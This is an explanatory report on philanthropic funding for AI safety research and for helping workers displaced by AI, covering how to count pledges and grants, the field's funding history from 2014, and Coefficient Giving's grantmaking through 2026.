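# Philanthropic funding of AI safety and of labour-market transition: where the money has gone

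## What is being compared, and how should the money be counted?

Philanthropists fund two main kinds of work on the consequences of artificial intelligence (AI): research to stop advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm, and help for workers whose jobs AI changes or removes. A common complaint is that donors have given heavily to work on the risk of human extinction and neglected the workers. Testing that complaint means comparing sums of charitable giving, which are easy to misread. For example, mistaking a headline sum for a yearly one can lead to an error of a factor of 25.

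AI safety research means technical and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, along with training people to do that work. Some of it concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is a wider term that also covers very large disasters from which humanity could recover. One grant in this field is the $160 million that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving approved in 2026 for Resolution, a new organisation working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving called this its largest AI safety grant ever.

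Labour-market transition work covers research, training, income support and job-matching for workers and places affected by technology-driven job change. The nearest counterpart to the Resolution grant is the money behind RAISE US, a nonprofit that former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched in June 2026. It plans to test retraining schemes, apprenticeships and wage insurance, which makes up part of the loss when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. By late October its backers had promised more than $735 million, as Allen reported in *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (2026). That total isn't directly comparable with the $160 million Resolution grant, because it combines several years of promises from more than thirty companies, foundations and families, while the $160 million is one approved grant from one funder.

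Many AI safety donors belong to the effective altruism movement or borrow its ideas. The movement dates from around 2010, and its members ask how a given amount of money or working time can do the most good. They compare causes by importance (how big the problem is), neglectedness (how little others spend on it) and tractability (how far extra money helps).

### Who counts as a donor

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company and gives it away in grants. The Ford, Gates and Rockefeller foundations are American examples. US law requires private foundations to list their grants in a public tax return, though the return can appear a year or more after the money is paid.

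Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, works much like a donor adviser. Its staff find and investigate grants, and most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The University of Waterloo, in *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025), described it as both a funder and an advisor, and put its giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion. That total includes global health and other causes, so it doesn't show how much the organisation has spent on AI. The *AI safety funder bulletin* calls the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large source of AI safety money, a "virtual fund". It runs grant rounds, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplies the money. In both cases the adviser and its donor count as one source, even when each publishes its own list of grants.

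Companies give both directly and through foundations they control. Google.org is Google's philanthropic arm. A company and its foundation can be closely linked; the president of the Walmart Foundation, for example, is also Walmart's senior vice president of philanthropy. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, is the nonprofit that controls the company, according to Beaty (2026) in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. Its wealth still depends on the company's fortunes, because it holds equity that Bloomberg Government, in *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025), valued at roughly $130 billion. It is best treated as a foundation, though one whose wealth is tied to an AI company.

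Direct gifts come out of a company's own budget. In November 2026 OpenAI, the company rather than the foundation, announced a £1 million donation to the King's Trust, a British youth charity, for training in AI skills. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is putting $200 million into outside research on how to prepare society for AI's economic effects, according to its *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). These gifts count as philanthropy here because the money leaves the company for a public purpose. A company's spending on its own safety researchers, or on retraining its own employees, is a business expense even if it benefits the public.

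### From pledge to payment

A pledge is a public promise of money, often over several years and often without named recipients. A commitment is money that a funder has approved for a named recipient or programme, whether or not the money has been paid. A disbursement is money that has reached the recipient.

Pledges and grants can differ enormously in size. By December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation had promised $25 billion for health research and for reducing the risks of AI, without saying how fast it would spend the money, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). The $40.5 million was the first round of grants under the foundation's new name, or about one dollar for every 600 promised. In 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit had made about 20 grants worth nearly $7.6 million, according to Impala's *OpenAI Inc*, a profile in a database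 of grantmakers. In March 2026 the foundation pledged to grant $1 billion within a year. How large a donor the foundation appears to be depends on which of these figures a writer uses.

Funders and journalists also use the words loosely. The Chronicle wrote that the foundation had "committed" the $25 billion, which is a pledge by the definitions above. *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (Rockefeller Foundation, 2026) announced a target of $1 billion in "multi-year commitments", with over half secured. On the same day, *One of the Democratic Party’s brightest stars is co-founding a group* (Boak, 2026) reported that the group was starting with more than $500 million "to deploy", which suggests cash already in the bank.

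Even an approved grant may not be paid in full. Resolution's $160 million grant consists of a $108 million base and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and how much computing power the work needs, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

The length of a grant also affects the comparison. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of the technology, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. Epoch's money covers three years and Redwood's covers two, so Epoch would get about $23 million a year and Redwood at least $35 million. Coefficient Giving reports what it commits in a year, not what it pays out, so multi-year grants like these raise the total for the year in which they are approved.

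An invented example shows how much a big pledge can shrink. Suppose a group of foundations promises $500 million over five years for "AI and society", and names five themes: schools, health, democracy, the arts and work. If the group spends evenly over time, that is $100 million a year. If it also divides the money evenly among the themes, work gets

$500 million ÷ 5 years ÷ 5 themes = $20 million a year.

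Comparing the full $500 million with one year of AI safety grants would overstate the workers' share by a factor of 25. Even the $20 million is a guess until grants appear, since the group might start slowly or focus much more on schools than on work.

Ten American foundations have promised half a billion dollars over five years through a coalition called Humanity AI, according to Almeida (2026). Its pooled fund was due to start making grants in 2026, but by February one member, the MacArthur Foundation, had already made $10 million in "aligned" grants of its own. If grants from members' existing portfolios count towards the half billion, the foundations might have given some of that money anyway.

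### Double counting, secrecy and new labels

Regranting means giving money to an intermediary that passes it on. Suppose the invented coalition gives its $20 million for work to a national training charity, which spends $2 million on its own staff and gives $18 million to community colleges. The coalition announces $20 million and the charity announces $18 million. Someone who adds the two announcements gets $38 million, but donors gave only $20 million.

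Both fields have many chains like this. Resolution's grant includes a small budget for regranting to outside alignment researchers and to the field's shared infrastructure. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a new fund that Oliver Habryka announced in 2026 is getting its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, which is itself funded by donations. A dollar that passes from a donor through the Long-Term Future Fund and Habryka's fund to a research group could be counted three times. On the labour side, RAISE US intends to pass capital on to training providers.

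Double counting is harder to avoid when a donor has several programmes. The OpenAI Foundation is an anchor partner of RAISE US. It is also putting an initial $250 million into grants, partnerships and its own direct work on AI's economic effects, according to Siddarth and Zaremba's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*. If its RAISE US gift comes out of the $250 million, adding the two sums counts the gift twice. The same problem arises with Anthropic and its research fund. It also arises with the software company Autodesk, which backs RAISE US and has its own $350 million programme to prepare people for AI jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026).

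RAISE US does not disclose individual donations, as Allen noted, so outsiders cannot work out the overlap or how much of the $735 million comes from companies and how much from foundations. The group also thanks three consulting firms for free research and advice, which has value but is not a cash gift. Gifts to AI safety can also go unreported, because a wealthy person who gives directly to a research group has no general duty to publish the gift, and an American public charity need not tell the public who its donors are. Unpublished gifts make a field's funding look smaller than it is and double counting makes it look larger, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

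A third difficulty is that funders can describe old kinds of programme as responses to AI. In August 2026 Walmart (2026) announced a workforce grant in Phoenix to help people build skills and move into better jobs "in a labor market being reshaped by artificial intelligence and other technological change". Workforce grants had the same aims long before chatbots became a concern. Mentioning AI does not by itself make the grant a response to AI, though the grant may be good and may well help people whom AI displaces.

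A donor's reputation can also mislead. Coefficient Giving is best known in AI circles for its safety grants, but in 2026 it offered $10–30 million for work on global health and wellbeing "in an era of transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Arizona State University's summary, *Funding Opportunity* (2026), the call concerns AI's risks and benefits for human health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries, so this is mainly global health money.

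Some worker programmes are also hard to classify. Google.org's $50 million for skilled trades will help train more than 300,000 people at a time when AI infrastructure projects are short of such workers, according to Axios' *Google launches $50 million skilled worker initiative* (2026). Some of the trainees may have lost other jobs, but the programme's main purpose is to fill vacancies that the AI boom has created rather than to help, for example, an office worker whose job has gone.

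### Two programmes that belong to neither field

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion over two years to widen access to AI. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) described the pledge as "at least" $1 billion and reported that the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, expected it to grow. According to *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* (Pollard, 2026), about $400 million each is for education and healthcare, and about $100 million each is for agriculture and for data sets in languages that AI models handle badly. The projects include a tool that checks clinicians' reports for overlooked symptoms and an app that advises small farmers on weather and pests.

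At $500 million a year, this pledge could tip the comparison on its own, so its classification matters. It is not AI safety research. Pollard observed that the foundation concentrates less on safeguards than on spreading the technology's benefits. The case for counting it as labour-market work is slightly better. Nurses, teachers and farmers are workers, and Bill Gates has asked how to protect people who lose their livelihoods to AI, but none of the four budget lines is for those people. The tools are meant to improve care, lessons and harvests.

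It is also hard to tell how much of the billion is new money. In January the Gates Foundation (2026) described a budget with about 70% going to global health and most of the rest to US education and to agriculture in poorer countries. The AI pledge covers nearly the same areas, so some of it may be existing work with AI added.

The OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund is much smaller and harder to classify. On 1 October 2026 the foundation named 163 community nonprofits that would share $50 million, or about $307,000 each on average. They work in support services, arts and culture, and local journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). One helps renters understand their rent records, and another, a jazz workshop in Nashville, wants to make its concert archive searchable. The fund supports local charities that are trying out AI, and it has little to do with catastrophic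 risk or job loss.

The fund's first round, in 2025, is harder to classify because its 208 recipients included groups that train young people for technology work, as Bloomberg Government reported. This report still leaves the whole fund out of both fields, because the 2026 grants are unrestricted and none of the fund's stated priorities concerns displaced workers. This omits a few relevant grants, but identifying them would take a lot of guesswork.

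### Counting rules

The comparisons that follow use these rules.

1. Sort money by its purpose. The donor's reputation and the word "AI" in a title do not settle the matter.
2. State whether a sum is a pledge, a commitment or a disbursement, using the definitions above even where the funder uses another word.
3. Annualise a multi-year sum before comparing it with one year's spending. If the funder has given no period, as with the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion, leave the sum out of yearly comparisons.
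4. Count a dollar once, where it leaves the original donor. Where two announcements may overlap, do not add them together.
5. From a pledge with several themes, count only the part that the donor has assigned to the field. An even split is an illustration and not evidence.
6. Where a group hides its individual gifts, keep its total whole instead of guessing at shares.
7. Leave out donated staff time and what companies spend on their own employees.
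8. List training for the construction of AI infrastructure separately from help for workers whose jobs AI has changed or removed.

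## How did philanthropy build the AI safety field before 2025?

In 2014 two small groups did almost all the world's AI safety research, on a combined $1.75 million. They were the Future of Humanity Institute, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford University, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that worked on the mathematics of keeping very capable AI systems aligned. By 2024 the field received more than $100 million a year, and annual giving has since multiplied again. A very small number of donors supplied most of that growth, and one of the largest went bankrupt within nine months of opening its fund.

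### Elon Musk's $10 million

The Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit that Jaan Tallinn co-founded, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Afterwards Elon Musk promised the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. Most of it would pay for technical work and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015), which Musk advised.

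The institute invited proposals for the first $6 million and got nearly 300. Open Philanthropy, which had made AI risk a priority that March, followed the selection closely, decided there were more good proposals than the money could cover, and added $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy explained that its grant also helped the institute work around a condition on Musk's gift, which allowed it to fund only $2 million of work in each of three years. One-year projects could use only the first year's money, so choosing any of them would have left some of the later money unspent. The extra grant paid for some of the short projects, and many other applicants agreed to spread their budgets over a longer period.

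In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute named 37 winning teams, which would share about $7 million. The title of its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, gives a larger sum because it includes $4 million of Musk's money reserved for later. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists the first round at $6.5 million. In July 2018, three and a half years after Musk pledged $10 million, the institute was still drawing on that money for a second round. According to the Future of Life Institute (2018), that round concentrated on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks.

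Most of the 2015 grants were small. The biggest, $1.5 million, was for a centre under Bostrom to study AI strategy and policy. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported a much smaller grant of $49,310, which paid for roughly a year of one part-time researcher at AI Impacts, a project on when human-level AI might arrive and what would follow. The institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy thought this pressure to keep budgets small might have helped drive away strong applicants from leading universities. It also suspected that their departure was part of the reason deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, was under-represented among the winners.

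Two of the grants, together about 2% of the round, concerned jobs. Moshe Vardi of Rice University received $69,000 for a one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work. Michael Webb of Stanford received $76,318 to study how to tax an automated economy, which may need more redistribution even though higher taxes can discourage the effort that technical progress depends on. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimal Transition to the AI Economy* lists the amount of his grant.

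### The first count of the field

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) was an early attempt to add up what the field spent. It put spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had a programme explicitly about AI safety.

The count covered organisations that were openly trying to reduce existential risk from machines far more intelligent than people. Where only part of an organisation's work fitted, the count included an estimated share. It assigned money to the year when the work happened, not the year when a donor announced the grant. For the Musk-funded projects, for example, the assumed spending was zero in 2015, 37% of the money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Totals built from grant databases use the approval date instead.

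These figures combine philanthropic funding with the cost of safety researchers at companies, guessed at $300,000 each. Google DeepMind and Google Brain, both part of Google's parent company, accounted for about $1.15 million of the 2016 total. Excluding them, as this report's rules require, lowers that total to about $5.4 million. Company salaries also exaggerated the field's growth, since a researcher who moved from a poorly funded nonprofit to OpenAI might add about ten times as much to the total without doing ten times as much work.

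The author acknowledged other weaknesses. The count left out policy work on AI's near-term effects and mainstream computer science that might turn out to be useful for safety. The forecast for 2017 was "a very loose guess", and the author could not rule out having counted some regranted money twice.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

The forecast was out of date within two months, when Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI in March 2017. Each year's $10 million was almost as large as the whole field's expected spending. Hoffman (2017) calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

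OpenAI was then a nonprofit that mostly did research to make AI more capable. It had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader arrangement in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy would receive no shares.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) openly justifies the grant more by its partnership with OpenAI than by what the money would buy. Open Philanthropy argued that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, the organisations building it would have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on risk. It expected a role inside one of those organisations to let it press for alignment research and planning for future policy problems, and to help it get to know leading researchers.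 The page also disclosed that OpenAI's Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Hoffman thought OpenAI had got the better deal. He reasoned that $30 million was too little to matter much to OpenAI, so it must have wanted something else, most likely Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety organisation. This is an inference about motives, but Open Philanthropy did agree that OpenAI had other substantial sources of money, which also weakens the separate criticism that the grant brought OpenAI into being. It is much harder to establish whether Karnofsky's board seat changed any of OpenAI's decisions, because outsiders rarely learn what one director achieved.

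The grant counts as AI safety funding under the counting rules because its purpose was to reduce risk, but it was general support, so it could also pay for research that made AI more powerful.

### Two funds for smaller projects

Open Philanthropy's typical grants were too large for someone who needed a few months' salary to learn the field. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began making grants in 2017, met some of this need. It pays for work on AI, pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-run future, and its median AI safety grant was about $25,000. Many of these grants went to people who were changing careers or doing independent research.

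The Survival and Flourishing Fund followed in 2019, with money from Tallinn. It used a method called the S-process to turn several evaluators' judgements into grant amounts, and its median AI safety grant was about $100,000. Stephen McAleese, who tallied AI safety funding from public grant records, estimated that the fund gave the field about $53 million in its first years, compared with about $10 million from the Long-Term Future Fund.

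The smaller fund was not fully independent of Open Philanthropy, which provided about 40% of its money in 2022. In 2023, an Open Philanthropy employee was still in the process of stepping down as the fund's chair. The two organisations began to separate that year, and Open Philanthropy switched to matching other donations, up to $3.5 million, to encourage the fund to find more donors.

### The FTX Future Fund

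A much richer funder entered the field in February 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a committed effective altruist, launched the FTX Future Fund. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By late June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. About $20 million of this was for AI, less than the fund gave either to preventing and surviving catastrophes such as pandemics or to the effective altruism movement itself.

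The fund gave money away quickly. More than 100 "regrantors" had budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each, and staff usually decided on their recommendations within 72 hours. Its open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks and led to 69 grants. Staff chose another 25 grants themselves, worth more than all the others combined.

McAleese estimated the fund's AI safety giving from February to August 2022 at $32 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave roughly $18 million to all its causes in all of 2022. McAleese's figure comes from a list of approved grants, so some of the money may never have been paid out.

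On 10 November, as customers struggled to get their money out of FTX, the fund's whole team resigned. In an open letter, they apologised that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments (Fortune, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a US court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Grantees who were still waiting for their money had lost it. Those who had already received it could be asked to return it, because a bankrupt company's managers can try to recover its past gifts to repay creditors. Gifts from the three months before the filing were especially vulnerable to this. The managers recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits, in all causes, without going to court. They decided that the smallest gifts were not worth pursuing, though some people with grants under $50,000 had already received letters asking for the money back. During Bankman-Fried's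 trial, FTX was considering whether it could recover the $6.5 million he had given to one of the larger recipients, the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, according to Nover in *Hard Numbers*.

Open Philanthropy was the obvious alternative for stranded grantees, and it opened a special application for them. But Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's own available assets had also lost almost half their value over the year, largely because share prices fell. It paused most new grants for AI, pandemics and effective altruism while it worked out how much stricter its funding standards needed to be.

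To set the new bar, staff ranked nearly all the grants that Open Philanthropy had made in those areas over the previous 18 months, together with some of FTX's. They chose a level that would let the remaining money last for decades. About 40% of the earlier grants, by value, would have cleared the new bar outright, and another 30% would have passed only under certain conditions, such as being quick to investigate. Open Philanthropy's middle estimate was that 55% would still have qualified.

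It is less clear how far total funding fell. In mid-2023 McAleese projected that the main effective altruist funders would give about 30% less to AI safety that year than in 2022. Other observers thought his figure for Open Philanthropy was too low, and Tallinn was raising his own giving. Several new funds also opened, but four of them together had less than $10 million. Tallinn was the main backer of the largest, Lightspeed Grants.

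### McAleese's count

McAleese published his overview in 2023 and updated it in January 2025. He added up grants from the public records of the main funders and estimated the rest. He counted work on the risks of advanced AI, especially existential risk, and excluded work on AI's effects on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. To avoid double counting, he removed Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund from its total.

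His figures for the three main funds in 2023 were $46 million from Open Philanthropy, about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, or roughly $80 million together. For 2024 he estimated a total of $111.2 million from a wider group of funders:

| Source | Estimated AI safety funding in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6 million |
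| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2 million |
| National Science Foundation, a US government agency | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, for outside researchers | $9.9 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $5 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million |
| AI Safety Fund, set up by an association of AI companies | $3 million |
| Manifund, a crowdfunding site | $1.5 million |
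| Others | $1 million |

The $111.2 million is not directly comparable with the $6.56 million for 2016, because the earlier count measured spending and included company researchers. McAleese estimated companies' safety research separately, at about $32 million a year (range $19–54 million), by multiplying guessed team sizes by salaries and overheads. His range for academic research not funded by effective altruist funders was far wider, from $220,000 to $64 million a year. That figure depends mostly on how much ordinary computer science counts as safety work. He also acknowledged missing some smaller funds and individual donors.

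He put Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving over its history at about $336 million, roughly 12% of the $2.8 billion it had given to all causes by then. This is a total for one funder, and it leaves out several things:

- what other donors, companies and governments spent;
- Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund, some of which went on to AI safety researchers;
- grants that it classed as building the effective altruism movement, even where they helped people into AI safety careers.

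The 12% share was also smaller than the organisation's reputation might suggest. Berger wrote that about 70% of its funding up to 2022 went to global health and wellbeing, a category that includes farm animal welfare. The remaining 30% was split among AI, pandemics and movement-building.

A few very large grants raised the total. The average AI safety grant was $1.67 million, while the median was $257,000. If the $336 million includes the OpenAI grant, which Open Philanthropy filed under AI risk, that grant makes up about 9% of it. Under the same heading, Open Philanthropy funded at least one event related to jobs, giving $120,000 to a Stanford workshop on the economic and social effects of transformative AI.

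### How much depended on one donor

By McAleese's figures, Open Philanthropy supplied 57% of AI safety funding in 2024, or 63% excluding the government's $10 million. Together, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied about 76% of non-government funding. Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn provided that money, and their total share was higher because they also gave through other funds.

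Open Philanthropy had recognised the danger of organisations depending on one funder years earlier. When it explained its OpenAI grant, it wrote that it was often reluctant to provide too much of any one organisation's budget, and was less comfortable with its share at other AI risk groups. An organisation with one dominant funder answers mainly to that funder, whose criticism then carries too much weight. If the funder withholds criticism to avoid this, almost nobody else is left to hold the organisation to account.

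In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth $665 million on paper, nearly twice the $336 million that McAleese attributed to Open Philanthropy. McAleese left the gift out of his yearly chart. A holding that large is hard to sell at the quoted price, and later estimates of what the institute could spend were lower. Under the rule of counting money when it leaves the original donor, the gift belongs in 2021 and may make Buterin the largest single donor of the period. It had little effect on yearly grants. McAleese estimated that the institute gave only about $5 million to AI safety in 2024.

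## How does Coefficient Giving choose its AI safety grants, and what has it funded?

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supplied more than half of the AI safety funding that McAleese counted for 2024. It expects to commit more than $1 billion to the field in 2026, about six times what it committed in 2024. It has also sped up its decisions, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

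### Donors and teams

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. For most of its history it had worked as outside staff for Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, and many people thought the two were the same. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explained that this was no longer quite true, because advising other donors had become a core part of the work. Other donors provided more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The rest came from Good Ventures.

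The organisation also turned its programmes into funds that outside donors can join. The main one for AI is the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. Several teams make grants in this area:

- The technical AI safety team pays for research on making AI systems more trustworthy and better aligned.
- The capacity-building team does what people in the field call fieldbuilding. It pays for training, conferences and other ways of bringing people into work on catastrophic risks.
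- Luke Muehlhauser's team works on AI governance and international policy.
- Caleb Watney, who joined from a think tank in July 2026, is building a separate team for AI policy in the United States. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) said that he would gradually take over this work from Muehlhauser.
- Claire Zabel's team looks for projects that would be especially useful if transformative AI arrives within the next few years, a possibility known as "short timelines".

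Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in the 2025 letter that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well. It spreads its money over work that looks useful in many possible futures.

### From first contact to approval

Coefficient Giving chooses its causes first and then compares grants within each one. Its staff can base some comparisons on measurements, for example by judging a project to reduce lead poisoning partly by how much lead remains in spices or paint. Nobody can observe a fall in the probability of a global catastrophe, so Coefficient Giving (2025) wrote that in such cases it relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and ranking proposals against one another. The decision depends heavily on the judgement of the person who investigates the grant.

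Some grants begin with an application, often in response to a public call for proposals. Others renew existing grantees' funding, and staff look especially for strong groups that could do much more with a bigger budget. Staff may also decide that an organisation should exist, find a founder and help them start it. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, reported that his organisation was doing more of this because it hadn't received good applications for many of the gaps it saw. His examples included a credible scorecard of AI companies, technology for checking whether parties keep to an AI agreement, and more specialised outside auditors.

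Creating an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, so Coefficient Giving closed one of its public calls to free up time. In September 2026 it opened Project Tailwind, a call for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives rather than for research proposals.

Coefficient Giving can now approve even very large grants quickly. Resolution, which is led by Geoffrey Irving and used to be called Sequent, said its $160 million grant was confirmed six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient Giving. Resolution wanted the money for researchers and the computing power they would need.

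Each proposal has a primary investigator on staff, who studies the plan and the people behind it and may suggest changes or encourage the applicant to ask for more money. The investigator then recommends a grant, and typically one other person must actively approve it. A grant of $160 million may well have needed more approvals.

Coefficient Giving shortened this process in two steps. In 2025 the technical team changed how it approved grants from its main call for proposals, which covered 21 research areas. In spring 2026 George Rosenfeld and Ryan Fugate led a wider project to speed up grantmaking, in which staff shortened investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for proposals clearly above the funding bar. The fastest grant that Coefficient Giving has described took 12 days from first conversation to approval. It was an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a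 Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

### How much has it committed?

Coefficient Giving put its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

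This growth surprised Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Berger. In March 2026 he warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time starting organisations that would need large budgets only in 2027 or 2028. In a spring hiring notice, Coefficient Giving expected to give around $1 billion to AI safety and preventing biological catastrophes combined. By September it expected to give more than $1 billion to AI safety alone, and it had already committed another $150 million to biosecurity.

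These sums are hard to reconcile with a figure Berger gave at about the same time. According to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), he said the whole organisation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. The remaining $1 billion, roughly, is too little to cover AI safety, biosecurity, farm animal welfare and several smaller causes. Berger may have been counting payments, while the AI total counts commitments that will take several years to pay. He may also have been using an older forecast.

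Coefficient Giving describes its totals as covering "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", without mentioning policy. The totals therefore probably leave out most grants from Muehlhauser's and Watney's teams, though some could count as security or fieldbuilding. Since AI safety research includes policy work, Coefficient Giving has probably given more to the field than it reports.

### Why do outside counts differ?

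McAleese's figure for 2024 was $63.6 million, about $104 million below Coefficient Giving's own. Most of the gap probably comes from how the organisation labels its grants. According to Berger's letter, the technical team accounted for $46 million of the 2024 total, which leaves $122 million for security and fieldbuilding. Much of the fieldbuilding money carries the label "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so a count based on the AI label misses it.

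The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, for example, teaches machine learning engineering to people who want technical jobs in AI alignment. Open Philanthropy classified its support for the program as capacity building, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, which copies entries from the grants database. It also put $140,000 for a conference on artificial general intelligence at Harvard in that category, according to Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*.

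McAleese's count included the policy grants that Open Philanthropy filed under AI risk, while Coefficient Giving's total seems to exclude policy grants. If so, his count omits more than $104 million in technical, security and fieldbuilding grants.

Timing explains some of the difference too. McAleese finished his update in January 2025, when some grants from late 2024 may not yet have appeared online. Staff also revise old entries. In May 2025, for example, they changed the amount of the Accelerator grant. Some grants may never have appeared, and outsiders can't tell how much they total.

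The funder bulletin's outside estimate for 2025 is about $400 million, higher than Coefficient Giving's official figure of $351 million. The estimate is the sum of 226 grants listed on the public pages of two funds. Those pages include policy work, and one of the funds covers global catastrophic risks in general, so some of the money may have nothing to do with AI.

The bulletin's count is probably also incomplete, with many small technical grants missing from the public pages. Berger wrote that the technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025, worth $157 million. If all of those were among the 226, the remaining $243 million would have come from about 26 grants averaging more than $9 million each, which is possible but less likely. Since the name change, each fund has shown "featured grants" in place of the old central database.

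Coefficient Giving's own figures are the better guide for both years, because its staff can see the unpublished grants. The figures probably leave out policy grants, so they are best treated as minimums. They also measure commitments, so one grant made late in the year can have a large effect on that year's total. The $36.6 million for Redwood Research in November 2025 equalled nearly a quarter of the technical team's total for the year.

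### What kinds of work does the money pay for?

Subtracting the technical team's grants from the published totals gives a rough division by type of work:

| Type of work | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million |
| Security and fieldbuilding (the remainder) | $122 million | $194 million |
| Total | $168 million | $351 million |

On these figures, technical research rose from 27% of the total to 45% in one year. Berger attributed the rise to better AI models making safety experiments easier. Promising research ideas were no longer scarce, and the field mainly lacked money and people. The technical team responded with its main call for proposals.

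The public database doesn't have enough detail to divide the grants more finely. It labels each grant by the team that made it, which doesn't always match what the money paid for. The Accelerator, for example, could reasonably count as technical safety or as fieldbuilding.

Several very large grants will change the division again in 2026. Of all the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for AI safety and other catastrophic risks, it made most in the first eight months or so of that year. It has described three large ones in some detail:

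| Recipient | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Rigorous alignment research, combining mathematical theory with experiments and using AI to do part of the work |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | To expand technical research, including on how to use AI systems safely even if they are not aligned |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | To roughly triple its capacity to measure and forecast AI progress, and to start programmes on the economics of AI |

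The three total about $298 million. They can't be converted to a combined annual figure because Resolution's announcement gives no end date. Redwood's new money may include what remains of its 2025 grant, so adding those two sums risks double-counting. Epoch's grant is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years.

Resolution plans to pay well above the usual rates at nonprofits and universities, though it won't match the shares that leading AI companies offer. It will also buy a lot of computing power for experiments and for AI models that help with proofs, but it doesn't intend to train large models of its own. The costs of salaries and computing help explain why a research group can now need more money than the entire field received in 2023.

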